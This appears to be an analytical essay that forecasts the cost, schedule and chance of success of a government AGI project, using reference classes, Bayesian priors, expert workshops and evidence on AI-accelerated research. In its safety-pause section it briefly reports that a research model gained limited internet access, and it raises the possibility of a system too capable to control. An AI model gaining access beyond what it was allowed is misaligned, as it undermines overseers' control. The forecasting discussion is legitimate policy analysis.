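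A reader of the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* went further and called the method useless because AGI research never had a clear "first trial". This objection seems weaker. Davidson's formula is equivalent to a spread of beliefs about how long the whole effort will take, and it doesn't require research to consist of separate attempts. The first-trial probability only sets the timescale of that spread. Someone who dislikes the term can instead ask how long a field like AI should take to have an even chance of success. The central estimate of 1/300 implies 299 years, which shows how pessimistic it was.

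### What has changed since 2021

Rerunning the formula in December 2026, with 70 failed years behind and only ten left before the end of 2036, lowers the chance of AGI with an f of 1/300 from 4.2% to 2.6%. The formula includes the six additional years without AGI but not the progress made in them. In 2020 the most striking new AI system was OpenAI's GPT-3, a text generator that cost an estimated $12 million in computing power to train, according to Levin and Maas. Today's systems write software and do useful research. Counting growth in computing power wouldn't solve the problem, because every increase that didn't produce AGI would also count as a failure.

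Davidson knew that his method excluded evidence of how close the field was. In 2021 he thought this made its near-term predictions too high, because AI was then so far from AGI. The same omission now makes them too low. He intended the result as a starting point for people to update on other evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the procedure:

new odds = old odds × k

Here k is how many times more likely the progress since 2021 would be if AGI were going to arrive by 2036 than if it were not. A 2.6% chance is odds of about 1 to 37. If k is 10, the chance rises to 21%, and if k is 50, it rises to 57%. Nobody can measure k, but solving the formula for k shows what a forecast assumes. Someone who accepts Davidson's starting point and gives AGI a 50% chance by 2036 must think k is about 37, while someone who gives it a 20% chance must think k is about nine.

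People who agree about what AI systems can do may still disagree about k. One person may think AI research mostly requires the ability to write software, while another may think that choosing good research questions is a separate ability and that progress on software is weak evidence of progress on it. People may also reject Davidson's starting point. Someone who began with an f of 1/50 would need a much smaller k to reach the same forecast.

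In late 2026, informed forecasts of when AGI will arrive range from a few years to several decades. In 2020, Levin and Maas wrote that a large share of AI researchers expected AI to outperform humans at many or all tasks within four or five decades, so the near end of the range has moved much more than the far end. Someone at the near end would expect the example project, which has a four-year plan, to be roughly on time or to lose the race to a company, while someone at the far end would expect it to run out of money before it builds AGI.

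### Success within one funded project

Davidson asked whether anyone would build AGI by a certain date. A government funding a project needs to know whether its own team will reach AIR-10 before the money runs out, and the answer can be quite different. Levin and Maas imagine ten national sprints toward AGI, of which nine start too early and one succeeds. AGI arrives in that scenario, but a sprint picked at random has only a 10% chance of building it.

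A single project also has less time. With an f of 1/300 and 70 years without success, Davidson's formula gives a 1.1% chance of success in the next four years and 1.9% in the next seven. More money could fit more research into each year, and if the project did ten ordinary years of research in one, the four-year figure would rise to about 10%. A factor of ten is generous, since the example project would spend less each year than the largest technology companies already spend combined.

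The true chance is probably well above these figures, because they leave out everything that has happened in AI since 2021. A government would probably start such a project only after that progress had convinced it. AIR-10 is also an easier target than AGI. But a company could reach it first, and the government might then stop its project.

It helps to split the forecast in two:

P(project succeeds) = P(AIR-10 is within reach in the time available) × P(the project gets there, if it is within reach)

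Evidence about the field helps estimate whether AGI can be built in time. Whether the project would then succeed depends on management, funding and politics. The Super Collider shows that a project can fail for these reasons even when the discovery it seeks is possible. If the first chance is 60% and the second is 70%, the project has a 42% chance of success. Both numbers are guesses, and a reader with a firm view on AI timelines can replace the first.

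The three finished projects give nearly the same estimate. One of them succeeded, so Laplace's rule puts the chance of success at 40%. The agreement is partly luck, given how few projects there are and why they were included. A 60% chance that the example project stops without reaching AIR-10 seems fair for this class, but someone could defend 40% or 80%.

The example project would cost $360 billion if it did as well against its budget as the genome project, and about $830 billion if its costs grew as much as the Super Collider's. A middle guess is $600 billion, or 50% over the baseline. The schedule is even less certain. The project would take a little over three years if it went as well as the genome project, and more than 12 if it slipped as badly as ITER, though Congress would probably lose patience long before then. Six years is a reasonable central guess if the project succeeds at all.

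## One project forecast from five classes

The five classes give forecasts for the example project that differ by hundreds of billions of dollars and up to two years. Part of the difference reflects real risk, since nuclear plants are riskier to build than solar farms, but part arises only because people compare the average project in one class with the typical project in another.

### The forecasts side by side

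This table applies each class's base rates to the whole project, which has a baseline of $400 billion and four years. Infrastructure has two rows because the forecasts based on solar and nuclear power differ so much. The "one-in-ten cost" is the amount that the project has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding.

| Reference class | Median cost | Mean cost | One-in-ten cost | Time to AIR-10 | Chance of stopping first |
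|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons (Oxford defense projects) | Just over $400 billion | $612 billion | $920 billion | 5–7 years | 40% |
| Space (NASA dataset) | $540 billion | $625 billion | $920 billion | 5.4 years | 33% or more |
| Infrastructure: solar power | $400 billion or less | $404 billion | Under $600 billion | No data | No data |
| Infrastructure: nuclear power | Over $600 billion | $880 billion | $1.4 trillion | 6.6 years | No data |
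| IT | $400 billion or less | $692 billion | $930 billion | 5 years | 60% |
| Big science | No data | No data | No data | 6 years | 60% |

Big science has no cost figures because three finished projects are too few to form a distribution. The earlier $600 billion figure for that class was a guess, and so is the six-year figure. Every figure in the last column is also a judgment based on a few cases, and the figure for space covers only politics and budgets.

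The space duration uses a larger sample than Apollo. *How to Solve Big Problems* (2022), which compares NASA with the rocket company SpaceX, gives a median schedule overrun of 34.8% and a mean of 57.2% for 122 NASA missions. With the mean overrun, the example project would take 6.3 years. For weapons, the upper figure is the MAUD committee's 69% overrun. The lower is the 33% average delay that the aerospace executive Norm Augustine found in defense and aerospace development, as reported in Acquisition Talk's *Why are analysts complicit in cost and schedule growth?* (2020). Neither figure accounts for schedules that are long from the start, though many ordinary weapons programs are planned to take a decade.

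Except for NASA and solar power, the one-in-ten costs are estimates from a fitted curve. The Oxford database gives the share of projects that ran at least 50% over budget and their average overrun. If a Pareto tail starts at that point, those two numbers determine the rest:

α = M ÷ (M − 1.5)

one-in-ten cost = $400 billion × 1.5 × (10q)^(1/α)

Here q is the share of projects in the tail, and M is their average final cost as a multiple of the budget. For IT, q is 0.183 and M is 5.53, so α is 1.37 and the one-in-ten cost is about $930 billion. The method seems to work reasonably well, since it gives $940 billion for Oxford's aerospace projects, close to the $920 billion from Prince and Smart's curve for NASA. The IT figure may be somewhat too high, because only 11% of IT projects in the 2022 study cost more than twice their budgets, which suggests one a little over $800 billion.

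Defense, aerospace and IT give surprisingly similar costs at this level of risk, but they differ more at the one-in-100 level. There, the same curves put the cost at about $1.9 trillion for aerospace, $3.5 trillion for defense and $5 trillion for IT. As in the IT forecast, overruns of that size mostly represent a higher chance of cancellation.

Large cost overruns also tend to come with long delays. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that the worst sixth of their IT projects had an average cost overrun of 200% and an average schedule overrun of almost 70%. With those overruns, the example project would cost $1.2 trillion and take nearly seven years. A planner who combines a high cost from the table with a typical duration is therefore describing an unlikely project.

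### Differences that come from the statistic

Suppose one analyst quotes NASA's median, $540 billion, and another quotes the IT mean, $692 billion. Of the $152 billion gap, $85 billion is the difference between NASA's median and mean. The remaining $67 billion comes from changing the class.

The order of IT and NASA projects reverses when they are compared by median overrun instead of average. The median IT project had no overrun, whereas Budzier and Flyvbjerg report that only 49% of defense projects, 9% of aerospace projects and 3% of nuclear projects finished on or under budget. An AGI project with the median IT overrun would therefore cost at least $140 billion less than one with the median NASA overrun, even though IT has the higher average.

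Nuclear power gives a higher cost forecast than space by both mean and median, so the difference comes from the class. Its mean is $255 billion higher, and its median is above $600 billion because more than half of nuclear projects ran at least 50% over budget.

The baseline can matter as much as the class. Researchers who used different samples and starting points from Prince and Smart's got quite different results for NASA:

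- Since 2009, 30 of 53 major NASA projects have kept their development cost overruns below 15%, according to GAO. NASA sets these baselines late. A median below 15% would put the example project under $460 billion.
- For 118 NASA missions, *How to Solve Big Problems* gives a median overrun of 45.8% and a mean of 90%, or $583 billion and $760 billion.
- GAO's *NASA Program Costs* (1992) compared 29 programs with the first estimates that NASA gave Congress. The median increase was 77%, which would mean $708 billion, and the changes ranged from a 44% decrease to a 426% increase.

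NASA's record alone can therefore support a median from under $460 billion to $708 billion. The $708 billion figure has the most relevant baseline, because the example project's $400 billion is the estimate at the formal decision to start. It also comes from the oldest data, and some of the cost increase behind it may be due to inflation or changes in the programs' goals. A forecaster who expects the government to go to Congress with a rough early estimate should still give it more weight than NASA's recent record.

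### Mixing the distributions

Planners of fusion power stations face a similar problem, since nobody has built one. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes how they have begun to add uplifts based on the cost records of other kinds of projects. It acknowledges doubts about whether risks carry over between fields, but calls this method the only pragmatic way to correct early estimates with real data. An AGI forecaster who borrows from several classes also has to decide how to combine them.

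One way is to treat the project as possibly belonging to each class, with a probability for each:

P(cost > x) = w₁P₁(cost > x) + w₂P₂(cost > x) + … + wₙPₙ(cost > x)

Each P is the chance of exceeding x in one class, and each w is the forecaster's probability that the project will behave like that class. The weights add up to 1. A weight of 0.2 on IT means a 20% chance that the whole project behaves like an IT project, not that IT makes up 20% of the budget. Statisticians call the resulting distribution a mixture.

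Suppose a forecaster thinks the project is equally likely to behave like Oxford's aerospace projects or its IT projects. The fitted curves give these chances:

| Final cost above | Aerospace | IT | Equal mixture | Share of the mixture's risk due to IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | 42% | 18% | 30% | 30% |
| $1 trillion | 8.3% | 9.1% | 8.7% | 52% |
| $2 trillion | 0.9% | 3.5% | 2.2% | 79% |
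| $4 trillion | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 93% |

Aerospace accounts for most of the risk of a moderate overrun, but IT accounts for nearly all of the risk of an extreme one. Even if IT's weight were reduced to 10%, it would still account for about 60% of the chance of exceeding $4 trillion, because its tail is much fatter.

The mixture's mean is the weighted average of the two means, about $666 billion. But with the 2025 study's α of 0.92 for IT, giving IT any weight makes the mixture's mean infinite.

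The Oxford database contains an unintended example of one fat-tailed project type dominating a mixed group. Flyvbjerg and colleagues divided its 11,011 projects into two groups. The first contains 612 solar, wind, transmission and pipeline projects, which they call "modular natives" because they are built from repeated standard units. These have an average overrun of 12% and an α of 2.63, so their mean and variance are both finite. The other 19 types have an average overrun of 54% and an α of 0.97, which implies an infinite mean. Flyvbjerg and colleagues present this as a contrast between modular and custom-built projects. However, *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* reports that IT is the only type whose own α is 1 or less. IT projects make up just over half of the second group, so they probably contribute more to its infinite mean than tunnels, mines or dams do.

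Budgeting at a fixed level of confidence makes this risk easy to miss. *Here There Be Dragons* (2020) compares four cost distributions with the same 70th percentile. An agency that funds projects at that level would give all four the same budget, and each would have a 30% chance of exceeding it. In slides for the same comparison, Smart (2010) shows that the 99th percentile of the fattest-tailed distribution is 1,000 times its 70th. This is an extreme case, with an α of about 0.5. With the α of 1.37 estimated here for IT, the ratio would be about 12 if the tail extended down to the 70th percentile, still far more than most budgets allow for.

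The weights are the weak point of a mixture because nobody has a record of how often AGI projects behave like IT projects. A forecaster can get almost any one-in-100 cost by changing the weight on the class with the fattest tail. The chance of failure depends less on the weights. Equal weights on weapons, space, IT and big science give a 48% chance of stopping before AIR-10, and any other weights on those four classes would give between 33% and 60%. The forecast is somewhat less certain than that range suggests, because all four failure rates are judgments and the calculation leaves out infrastructure.

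### Splitting the project into parts

A forecaster can instead accept that the project is several kinds of project at once. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues recommend breaking projects with no direct precedent into pieces that others have built before, and comparing each piece with its own class.

The example project has a $320 billion construction share and an $80 billion software and research share. The earlier central guesses for these shares, $370 billion and $100 billion, total $470 billion. Replacing the software guess with the published IT mean raises the total to $508 billion. Both totals are well below the $612 billion to $692 billion that the weapons, space and IT averages imply for the whole project, because most of the money buys repeated equipment.

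The lower total is plausible, but it leaves out the work of making the parts fit together. It also assumes that the budget covers the right parts. If AIR-10 turned out to need twice as much computing power as planned, the project would have to build more data centers, and no one could have predicted the extra cost from construction records.

The mean of a total is always the sum of the parts' means, even when the parts affect one another. Other figures, such as the chance that two parts both run far over budget, depend on how the parts are related. Suppose that construction has a 10% chance of running more than 50% over budget and software has an 18% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that both do so is 0.10 × 0.18, or 1.8%. If an overrun that large in construction always came with one in software, the chance of both would be 10%.

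Overruns in different parts of the project would probably not be independent. If the data centers opened nine months late and the researchers stayed on the payroll, the $80 billion software side of the project would spend up to another $15 billion at its average rate, a 19% overrun even with no mistakes in the software. A change in the model's design could force engineers to alter both the code and the buildings, and a funding cut by Congress would delay everything.

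Assuming independence does more damage as the number of parts grows. For a project made of n equal parts, the spread of the total overrun is:

spread of total = s × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)

Here s is the spread (standard deviation) of each part's overrun, and ρ is the correlation between any two parts, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Let s be 80 percentage points, close to the spread in the NASA data. With no correlation, the spread falls to 25 points for ten parts and 8 points for 100. With a correlation of just 0.3, it is 49 points for ten parts and 44 for 100, and it never falls below about 44 however finely the planner divides the work. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence can make a forecast look precise just by adding rows to a spreadsheet. (For parts with very fat tails, the standard deviation may not exist, and independence would offer even less protection.)

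Some evidence suggests that people make this mistake. In a study of cost growth on 112 NASA missions, Smart (2009) warned that relying on historical average correlations lends support to "a portfolio effect that does not exist". Agencies expect savings on some missions to offset overruns on others more than they do. The parts of one AGI project would have even more in common than these separate missions.

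Acquisition Talk also quotes Smart on ten projects whose analysts had estimated a 90th percentile for cost. Eight exceeded it. If the estimates had been sound and the projects unrelated, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 2.7 million. The analysts may have ignored correlation, set baselines too low or assumed tails that were too thin, and ten projects are a small sample. Still, a planner should distrust any high-end cost that comes from adding up the project's own parts.

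Wrongly assuming that delays are independent can make a schedule forecast too pessimistic. Suppose a training run needs ten data centers, each with an 80% chance of opening on time. If delays at the sites are unrelated, the chance that all ten are ready on time is only 11%. If all delays come from one shared cause, such as a shortage of transformers, the chance is 80%. Correlated delays also make it more likely that every site is late.

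### Reporting the range

The third approach is to give every class's answer and attach no weights. Across the classes, the example project's mean cost would be $404 billion to $880 billion. It would take five to seven years and have a 33% to 60% chance of stopping before AIR-10. This approach avoids inventing probabilities that nobody has evidence for and makes disagreements easy to see, but it gives a budget office very little guidance on how much to set aside.

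An unweighted range depends only on its two most extreme classes, so the choice of which classes to include determines the range. The Olympic Games have a mean cost overrun of 159% in the data that Budzier and Flyvbjerg compiled, and none of the 23 Games finished on budget. Including them would raise the top of the range from $880 billion to more than $1 trillion. Budzier and Flyvbjerg attribute part of the overruns to the fixed opening date, which means that organizers can only solve problems by spending more. An AGI project can be delayed, as nearly all the projects in the other classes were, although a government that believed it was racing China might treat its own deadline as fixed.

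Planners who have a full distribution can apply the "20-50-70" rule, which Budzier and Flyvbjerg describe in use on other megaprojects. Planners test whether the benefits justify a cost that has a 20% chance of being too low, set a budget that has a 50% chance of being too low, and give the delivery team a stretch target that it has a 70% chance of missing. On the NASA data, an AGI project would need to be worth doing at about $710 billion and would get a budget of $540 billion. The team's target would be lower still. The team gets a separate target because knowing the larger figures might encourage it to spend that much.

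A range can also provide a floor. In 2004 a Swedish official asked Flyvbjerg how much the country should collect from its nuclear industry to pay for dismantling reactors and storing the waste. Flyvbjerg had no data on decommissioning and didn't think he could help. As Flyvbjerg and colleagues tell it in *The Uniqueness Trap*, the official proposed using Flyvbjerg's figures for roads, bridges, tunnels and rail as a minimum, on the assumption that decommissioning would be riskier. The government could start collecting money and raise the payments as it learned more. Later data only partly support this assumption. Flyvbjerg and colleagues' 2026 paper on modular natives gives nuclear decommissioning a mean overrun of 34%, above roads (15%) and bridges (26%) but slightly below tunnels (36%) and rail (39%).

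The component forecast of about $470 billion could be such a floor for the example project. It includes the parts with good precedents and allows little for the research, where surprises are more likely to raise the cost than lower it.

### The 2025 workshop on who would build AIR-10

Few people have given forecasters reference classes for a national AGI project and recorded how they used them. Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, did so in 2025 for *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. Their question differed from the one in this section's table. They asked participants to imagine that someone in the United States develops the first AIR-10 system by the end of 2035, and to estimate the chance that a government-led project builds and acquires it.

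Eleven people attended the three-hour online session. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy, with experience at places such as the Pentagon, the CIA and major AI companies. The organizers used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), in which people forecast privately, see one another's numbers and reasons, discuss them and forecast again. Unlike some older methods, it doesn't require them to agree.

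Partway through, participants saw data on 35 past US innovations, grouped into five classes.

| Reference class | Government-led share | Why AIR-10 might belong |
|---|---|---|
| Past AI developments | 23% | It would be the next in the series |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | It would affect many industries |
| Dual-use technologies | 57% | It would have both helpful and harmful uses |
| Ambitious science and engineering | 63% | It is hard to build, with an uncertain payoff |
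| Megaprojects | 78% | It may cost more than 0.1% of GDP |

The organizers also supplied a tool that let participants weight the classes. It used a regression to estimate how much membership in each class raised or lowered the chance that the government had led, then combined those effects for a technology that belonged to all five. With equal weights, it gave a 59% chance of a government-led project, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%. The plain average of the five shares is 52%. The tool avoids having to choose one class, but 35 cases are very few for estimating five effects, as the wide interval suggests.

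Participants' final estimates averaged 34%, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. Participants thought the most likely form was a government-led consortium of laboratories, at 14%, followed by a single private contractor at 9%. They gave 4% each to a government laboratory and a company nationalized partway through, and 3% to legal compulsion. If a government project built the system, participants gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control it.

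The reference classes had some effect. Eight of the eleven participants wrote that the data had led them to raise their estimates, and those who named a class mentioned megaprojects most often. But the changes were small on average. Initial forecasts also accounted for 90% of the variation in final ones (an R² of 0.9), though this is weaker evidence of a small effect, because R² would be high even if everyone had moved up by the same large amount. Participants did not become more certain either, as the average width of their intervals went from 48.9 percentage points to 50.1.

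Participants had reasons for staying below 59%. Four thought the government would prefer to support private companies, and four thought AIR-10 might arrive before a slow-moving government had started a project. Three expected officials to acquire a system only after a company had built it. But three thought competition with China could force the government to act. The arguments about timing draw on the current state of AI, which none of the historical classes reflect, so it seems reasonable that they lowered the forecasts. Participants may also have stuck to their first guesses. The workshop had no control group, and nobody can score its forecasts yet.

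None of these numbers is a forecast of cost or of a project's success. All 35 innovations exist, so the data can't show how often government projects fail, and the 34% already assumes that somebody succeeds. It also combines two separate chances:

P(government builds it first) = P(government starts a project in time) × P(that project gets there first)

Both probabilities are conditional on AIR-10 arriving in the United States by the end of 2035. A 40% chance of starting and an 85% chance of winning give 34%, as do the same two figures swapped. The two cases have opposite implications for a government deciding whether to fund the example project, and the workshop didn't ask participants which was closer to their view.

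## Does AGI fit any existing class?

All the forecasts so far assume that an AGI project would be similar enough to past projects to build bombs, rockets, power stations, software or particle accelerators for their records to be useful. There are at least five reasons to doubt this. They are largely independent, so a forecaster can accept one and reject the others.

### No agreed finish line

Past schedules are useful only if people can tell when the new project is finished. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists who wrote *AGI is not a milestone* for AI Snake Oil, argue that nobody will be able to tell when AGI has been achieved. The atomic bomb made sense as a goal because an explosion proved that the project had succeeded and the bomb's effects were immediate. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AGI to have no such clear proof of success and no immediate effects.

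Every way of defining AGI arguably has a serious flaw. OpenAI's 2018 definition, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, depends on how businesses use AI and what laws allow, so nobody can test it in a laboratory. Definitions based on a system's inner workings, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect, are hard to check. Most definitions rely on test scores, which developers can raise without making a system more useful. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen considered it AGI, while others saw only a marginal improvement.

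The problem has affected contracts as well. A clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once let OpenAI's board end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology by declaring that the company had achieved AGI. According to natlikethat's *Why there is no AGI*, the companies replaced that clause in April 2026 with a fixed date in 2032.

AIR-10 avoids part of this objection because it measures how much a system speeds up AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves distinguish AGI from self-improving AI and want early warning systems for self-improvement. Japan's Fifth Generation project, the Human Brain Project and NASA's pursuit of "preeminence in space" also had vague goals. The lack of a finish line is therefore a good reason to give the Moon landing less weight and the state AI programs more, but not to discard every class.

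### AI that speeds up its own development

AI systems, unlike bridges, already help to build their successors. If that help is large and growing, schedules from other fields could be far too long for an AGI project.

The evidence from Google is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although some parts of the work were becoming automated. On November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

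Both statements could be true. AI might do a large share of the work while progress stays at its old pace, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. The term "recursive self-improvement" is also loose enough to cover AI that helps scientists write and debug code. AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions. Google released four Gemini 4 models in just over five weeks, which shows a faster release schedule but not necessarily faster progress.

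Stronger evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic, where METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

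The main public measurement is an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that capabilities depend on both better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows at its old rate, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' time and computing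 power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple model gives:

speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in labor × speed-up in computing)

With no extra computing, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress requires a ninefold speed-up in labor. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, which she calls very uncertain, because ideas become harder to find. She notes that Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code was as good as before, though others at METR disagree.

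A system that speeds up labor tenfold might or might not pass the AIR-10 test, depending on how much computing the teams in the experiment get. If the teams working for one week with AI got one week's worth of computing, the formula gives a speed-up of √(10 × 1), or about 3, and the system would fail. If they got ten weeks' worth, it gives √(10 × 10), or 10, and the system would pass. On this rough model, a company might be almost at AIR-10 or far from it, depending on a rule the project's organizers would have to choose.

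The effect of faster research on the example project's schedule depends on what limits the project. If the plan needs three years for data centers and one for final training and testing, doubling the pace of research saves only six months. If existing computers are enough and research is the only constraint, the same doubling cuts the schedule from four years to two. If the pace instead starts at today's level and doubles every year, the four years of research would take about 1.9 years.

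Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that such acceleration can continue indefinitely. They expect limits from computing costs, slow real-world data collection and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas, though they concede they could be wrong. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

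Reference classes can still be partly useful if AI speeds up research, because they measure how far plans miss, not how long work takes. A government that expected the speed-up would write a shorter plan, which could still prove too optimistic. But the record of railways and power stations is a poor guide to the research part of the schedule, because recent forecasts of AI progress have sometimes been too pessimistic, a mistake that planners of such projects rarely make. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

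### Companies already work at this scale

The Manhattan Project and Apollo built industries that barely existed. A national AGI project would instead join or take over work that companies already do, often with larger budgets. Alphabet alone planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, about twice the example project's annual budget. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the expertise is also private, with hundreds of thousands of AI technologists working in companies rather than government laboratories.

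Both situations have some precedent. The US government took control of the country's private railroads in December 1917 and returned them in 1920. The Human Genome Project gained a private rival, Celera, in 1998 and that year moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. Neither case is enough for a base rate, but they suggest that a forecaster should look at takeovers and public-private races as well as projects that began from nothing.

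Private ownership also makes it harder for a government to set an accurate baseline. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version of the document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

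A government relying on published figures might therefore pay for research that companies had already finished. It could avoid this by requiring companies to disclose their progress before it set a budget. If it took over a company, it would also have to agree on a price, which none of the overrun data covers. Construction records would still be useful for the new data centers, which would need permits, turbines and transformers.

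### Trends instead of analogies

Someone who wants to know when AI will reach a certain level could extend a trend line instead of comparing AI with bombs and railways. Berg and Ho did this for computing power when they assumed that each dollar would buy 30% more of it every year. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks capability directly, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released between 2022 and October 2025.

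METR's best-known trend is in the "time horizon", the length of task that an AI model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the organization's 2026 update, puts more recent growth at a factor of ten a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months.

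The forecast depends heavily on which of these rates is used. Going from tasks that take one working day to tasks that take a working year of 250 days requires about eight doublings, which would take 4.6 years at the old rate and 2.4 at the new one. The commentary also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, one source of rapid gains, made up a sizable share of spending on computing.

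Trends have an advantage over analogies because they come from AI itself. But a forecaster still has to decide which point on the graph corresponds to AIR-10, and a model can do well on well-defined tasks without being good at choosing research questions. Trends also describe the whole field, so they don't estimate whether Congress will keep funding the project or whether a new agency can manage its contractors.

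Measured trends are therefore the better guide to one part of the earlier formula for a project's chance of success, whether AIR-10 is achievable. Reference classes are the better guide to the other part, whether a government project would achieve it, and to what it would cost.

### Stopping for safety

An AGI project might also stop because its product seemed dangerous. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Pressure for longer delays is growing. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that over a thousand employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to help them pace AI progress.

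The length of the pause matters most. An eleven-day pause would take up less than 1% of a four-year schedule and cost the example project about $3 billion at its average rate of spending. Past projects have had much longer safety stops. NASA flew no astronauts for about 20 months after the Apollo fire, and regulators have often halted work on nuclear plants. Overrun data already include delays of this kind.

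AI is unusual because progress itself can be the reason to stop. After the Apollo fire, NASA could fix the fault and continue, whereas an AGI project might stop because its system had become too capable for anyone to control. The risk of stopping could therefore be greatest just before the project succeeded. Sweden is a partial precedent, because it decided that it was safer without a nuclear bomb.

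A forecaster can add this risk separately. Equal weights on weapons, space, IT and big science gave a 48% chance of stopping before AIR-10. If there were also a 10% chance that an otherwise successful project stopped permanently for safety reasons, the total chance of stopping would be 1 − 0.52 × 0.9, or 53%. The 10% is only an illustration, because no one could estimate it from records of past projects.

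### Uniqueness bias

Managers of ordinary projects also insist that theirs are unique. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, calls this uniqueness bias, the tendency to see one's project as more singular than it is. Some make the claim deliberately, because sponsors are more likely to fund something that looks new. He also argues that deliberate distortion is probably the most important bias in very large projects. The backers of an AGI project would have a motive to call it unique, since that would excuse them from comparing their budget with those of other projects.

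*Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) tested whether managers who make this claim have worse results. The researchers contacted 365 organizations, of which 34 supplied usable records, and interviewed the leaders of 219 completed IT projects. Each leader rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly they agreed that the project was "unique, and therefore it is difficult to compare with other projects". About 27% answered 7 or higher.

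The average cost overrun rose by about five percentage points with each extra point on the scale. The fitted line implies that projects rated 1 finished about 6% under budget on average, while those rated 10 finished about 38% over. The estimate of this gap is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 78 percentage points. The reported chance of an overrun of at least 76% rose from 1% to 37%, though the published coefficients give about 30% for the top rating. The ratings had no detectable relationship with delays.

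The researchers then compared the 59 projects rated 7 or higher with thousands of others in a larger database and found a similar earlier or simultaneous project for every one. Five of the supposedly unique projects were banks' efforts to comply with new regulations that every other bank in the same country also had to follow. Another manager gave the top rating to installing a standard warehouse program in the Czech Republic, although the company had already installed it at nearly 1,000 other sites.

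Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that perceived and actual uniqueness are uncorrelated. Their evidence shows that managers exaggerate how unique their projects are, but it can't establish a lack of correlation, because none of the projects they checked was unique and they didn't check the ones rated low on uniqueness.

It is also unclear whether believing in uniqueness causes overruns. The leaders gave their ratings after the projects had finished, and a project that went badly may seem more unusual in hindsight. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out statistically, but think the bias probably causes the overruns. Real difficulty could also explain part of the pattern. Projects with many unknowns in their design were rated more unique, and in one of the researchers' models those unknowns also predicted extreme overruns.

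The study's biggest limitation for AGI is that none of its projects were really new, so it can't show how well reference classes work for a new project or how large the overrun would be. It does show that a manager's belief that a project is new is poor evidence that it is. That is a good reason to ask exactly what is new about an AGI project and what has been done before under another name.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues doubt that truly unique projects exist. They asked hundreds of managers for an example, and the best suggestion was the first mobile text messaging service. Others in the room objected that the telegraph, telephone and fax machine were precedents. That standard is so loose that almost anything has a precedent, but the precedent may not help much with a budget. Apollo supports their view better, because NASA's leaders insisted that the necessary knowledge and technology already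 existed, though nobody can yet claim the same about AIR-10.

### Designs too different to compare

Writers on nuclear construction are more willing to admit that the method has limits. Locatelli rules it out for radically different reactor designs and also warns against using it when there are too few comparable projects. His example is decommissioning nuclear plants, but Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe using transport data to set a minimum for decommissioning in Sweden.

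The borrowed data turned out to be a reasonable rough guide for decommissioning, but that work mostly uses known techniques. An AGI project's research is closer to a radically different design, so borrowed data could be much further off.

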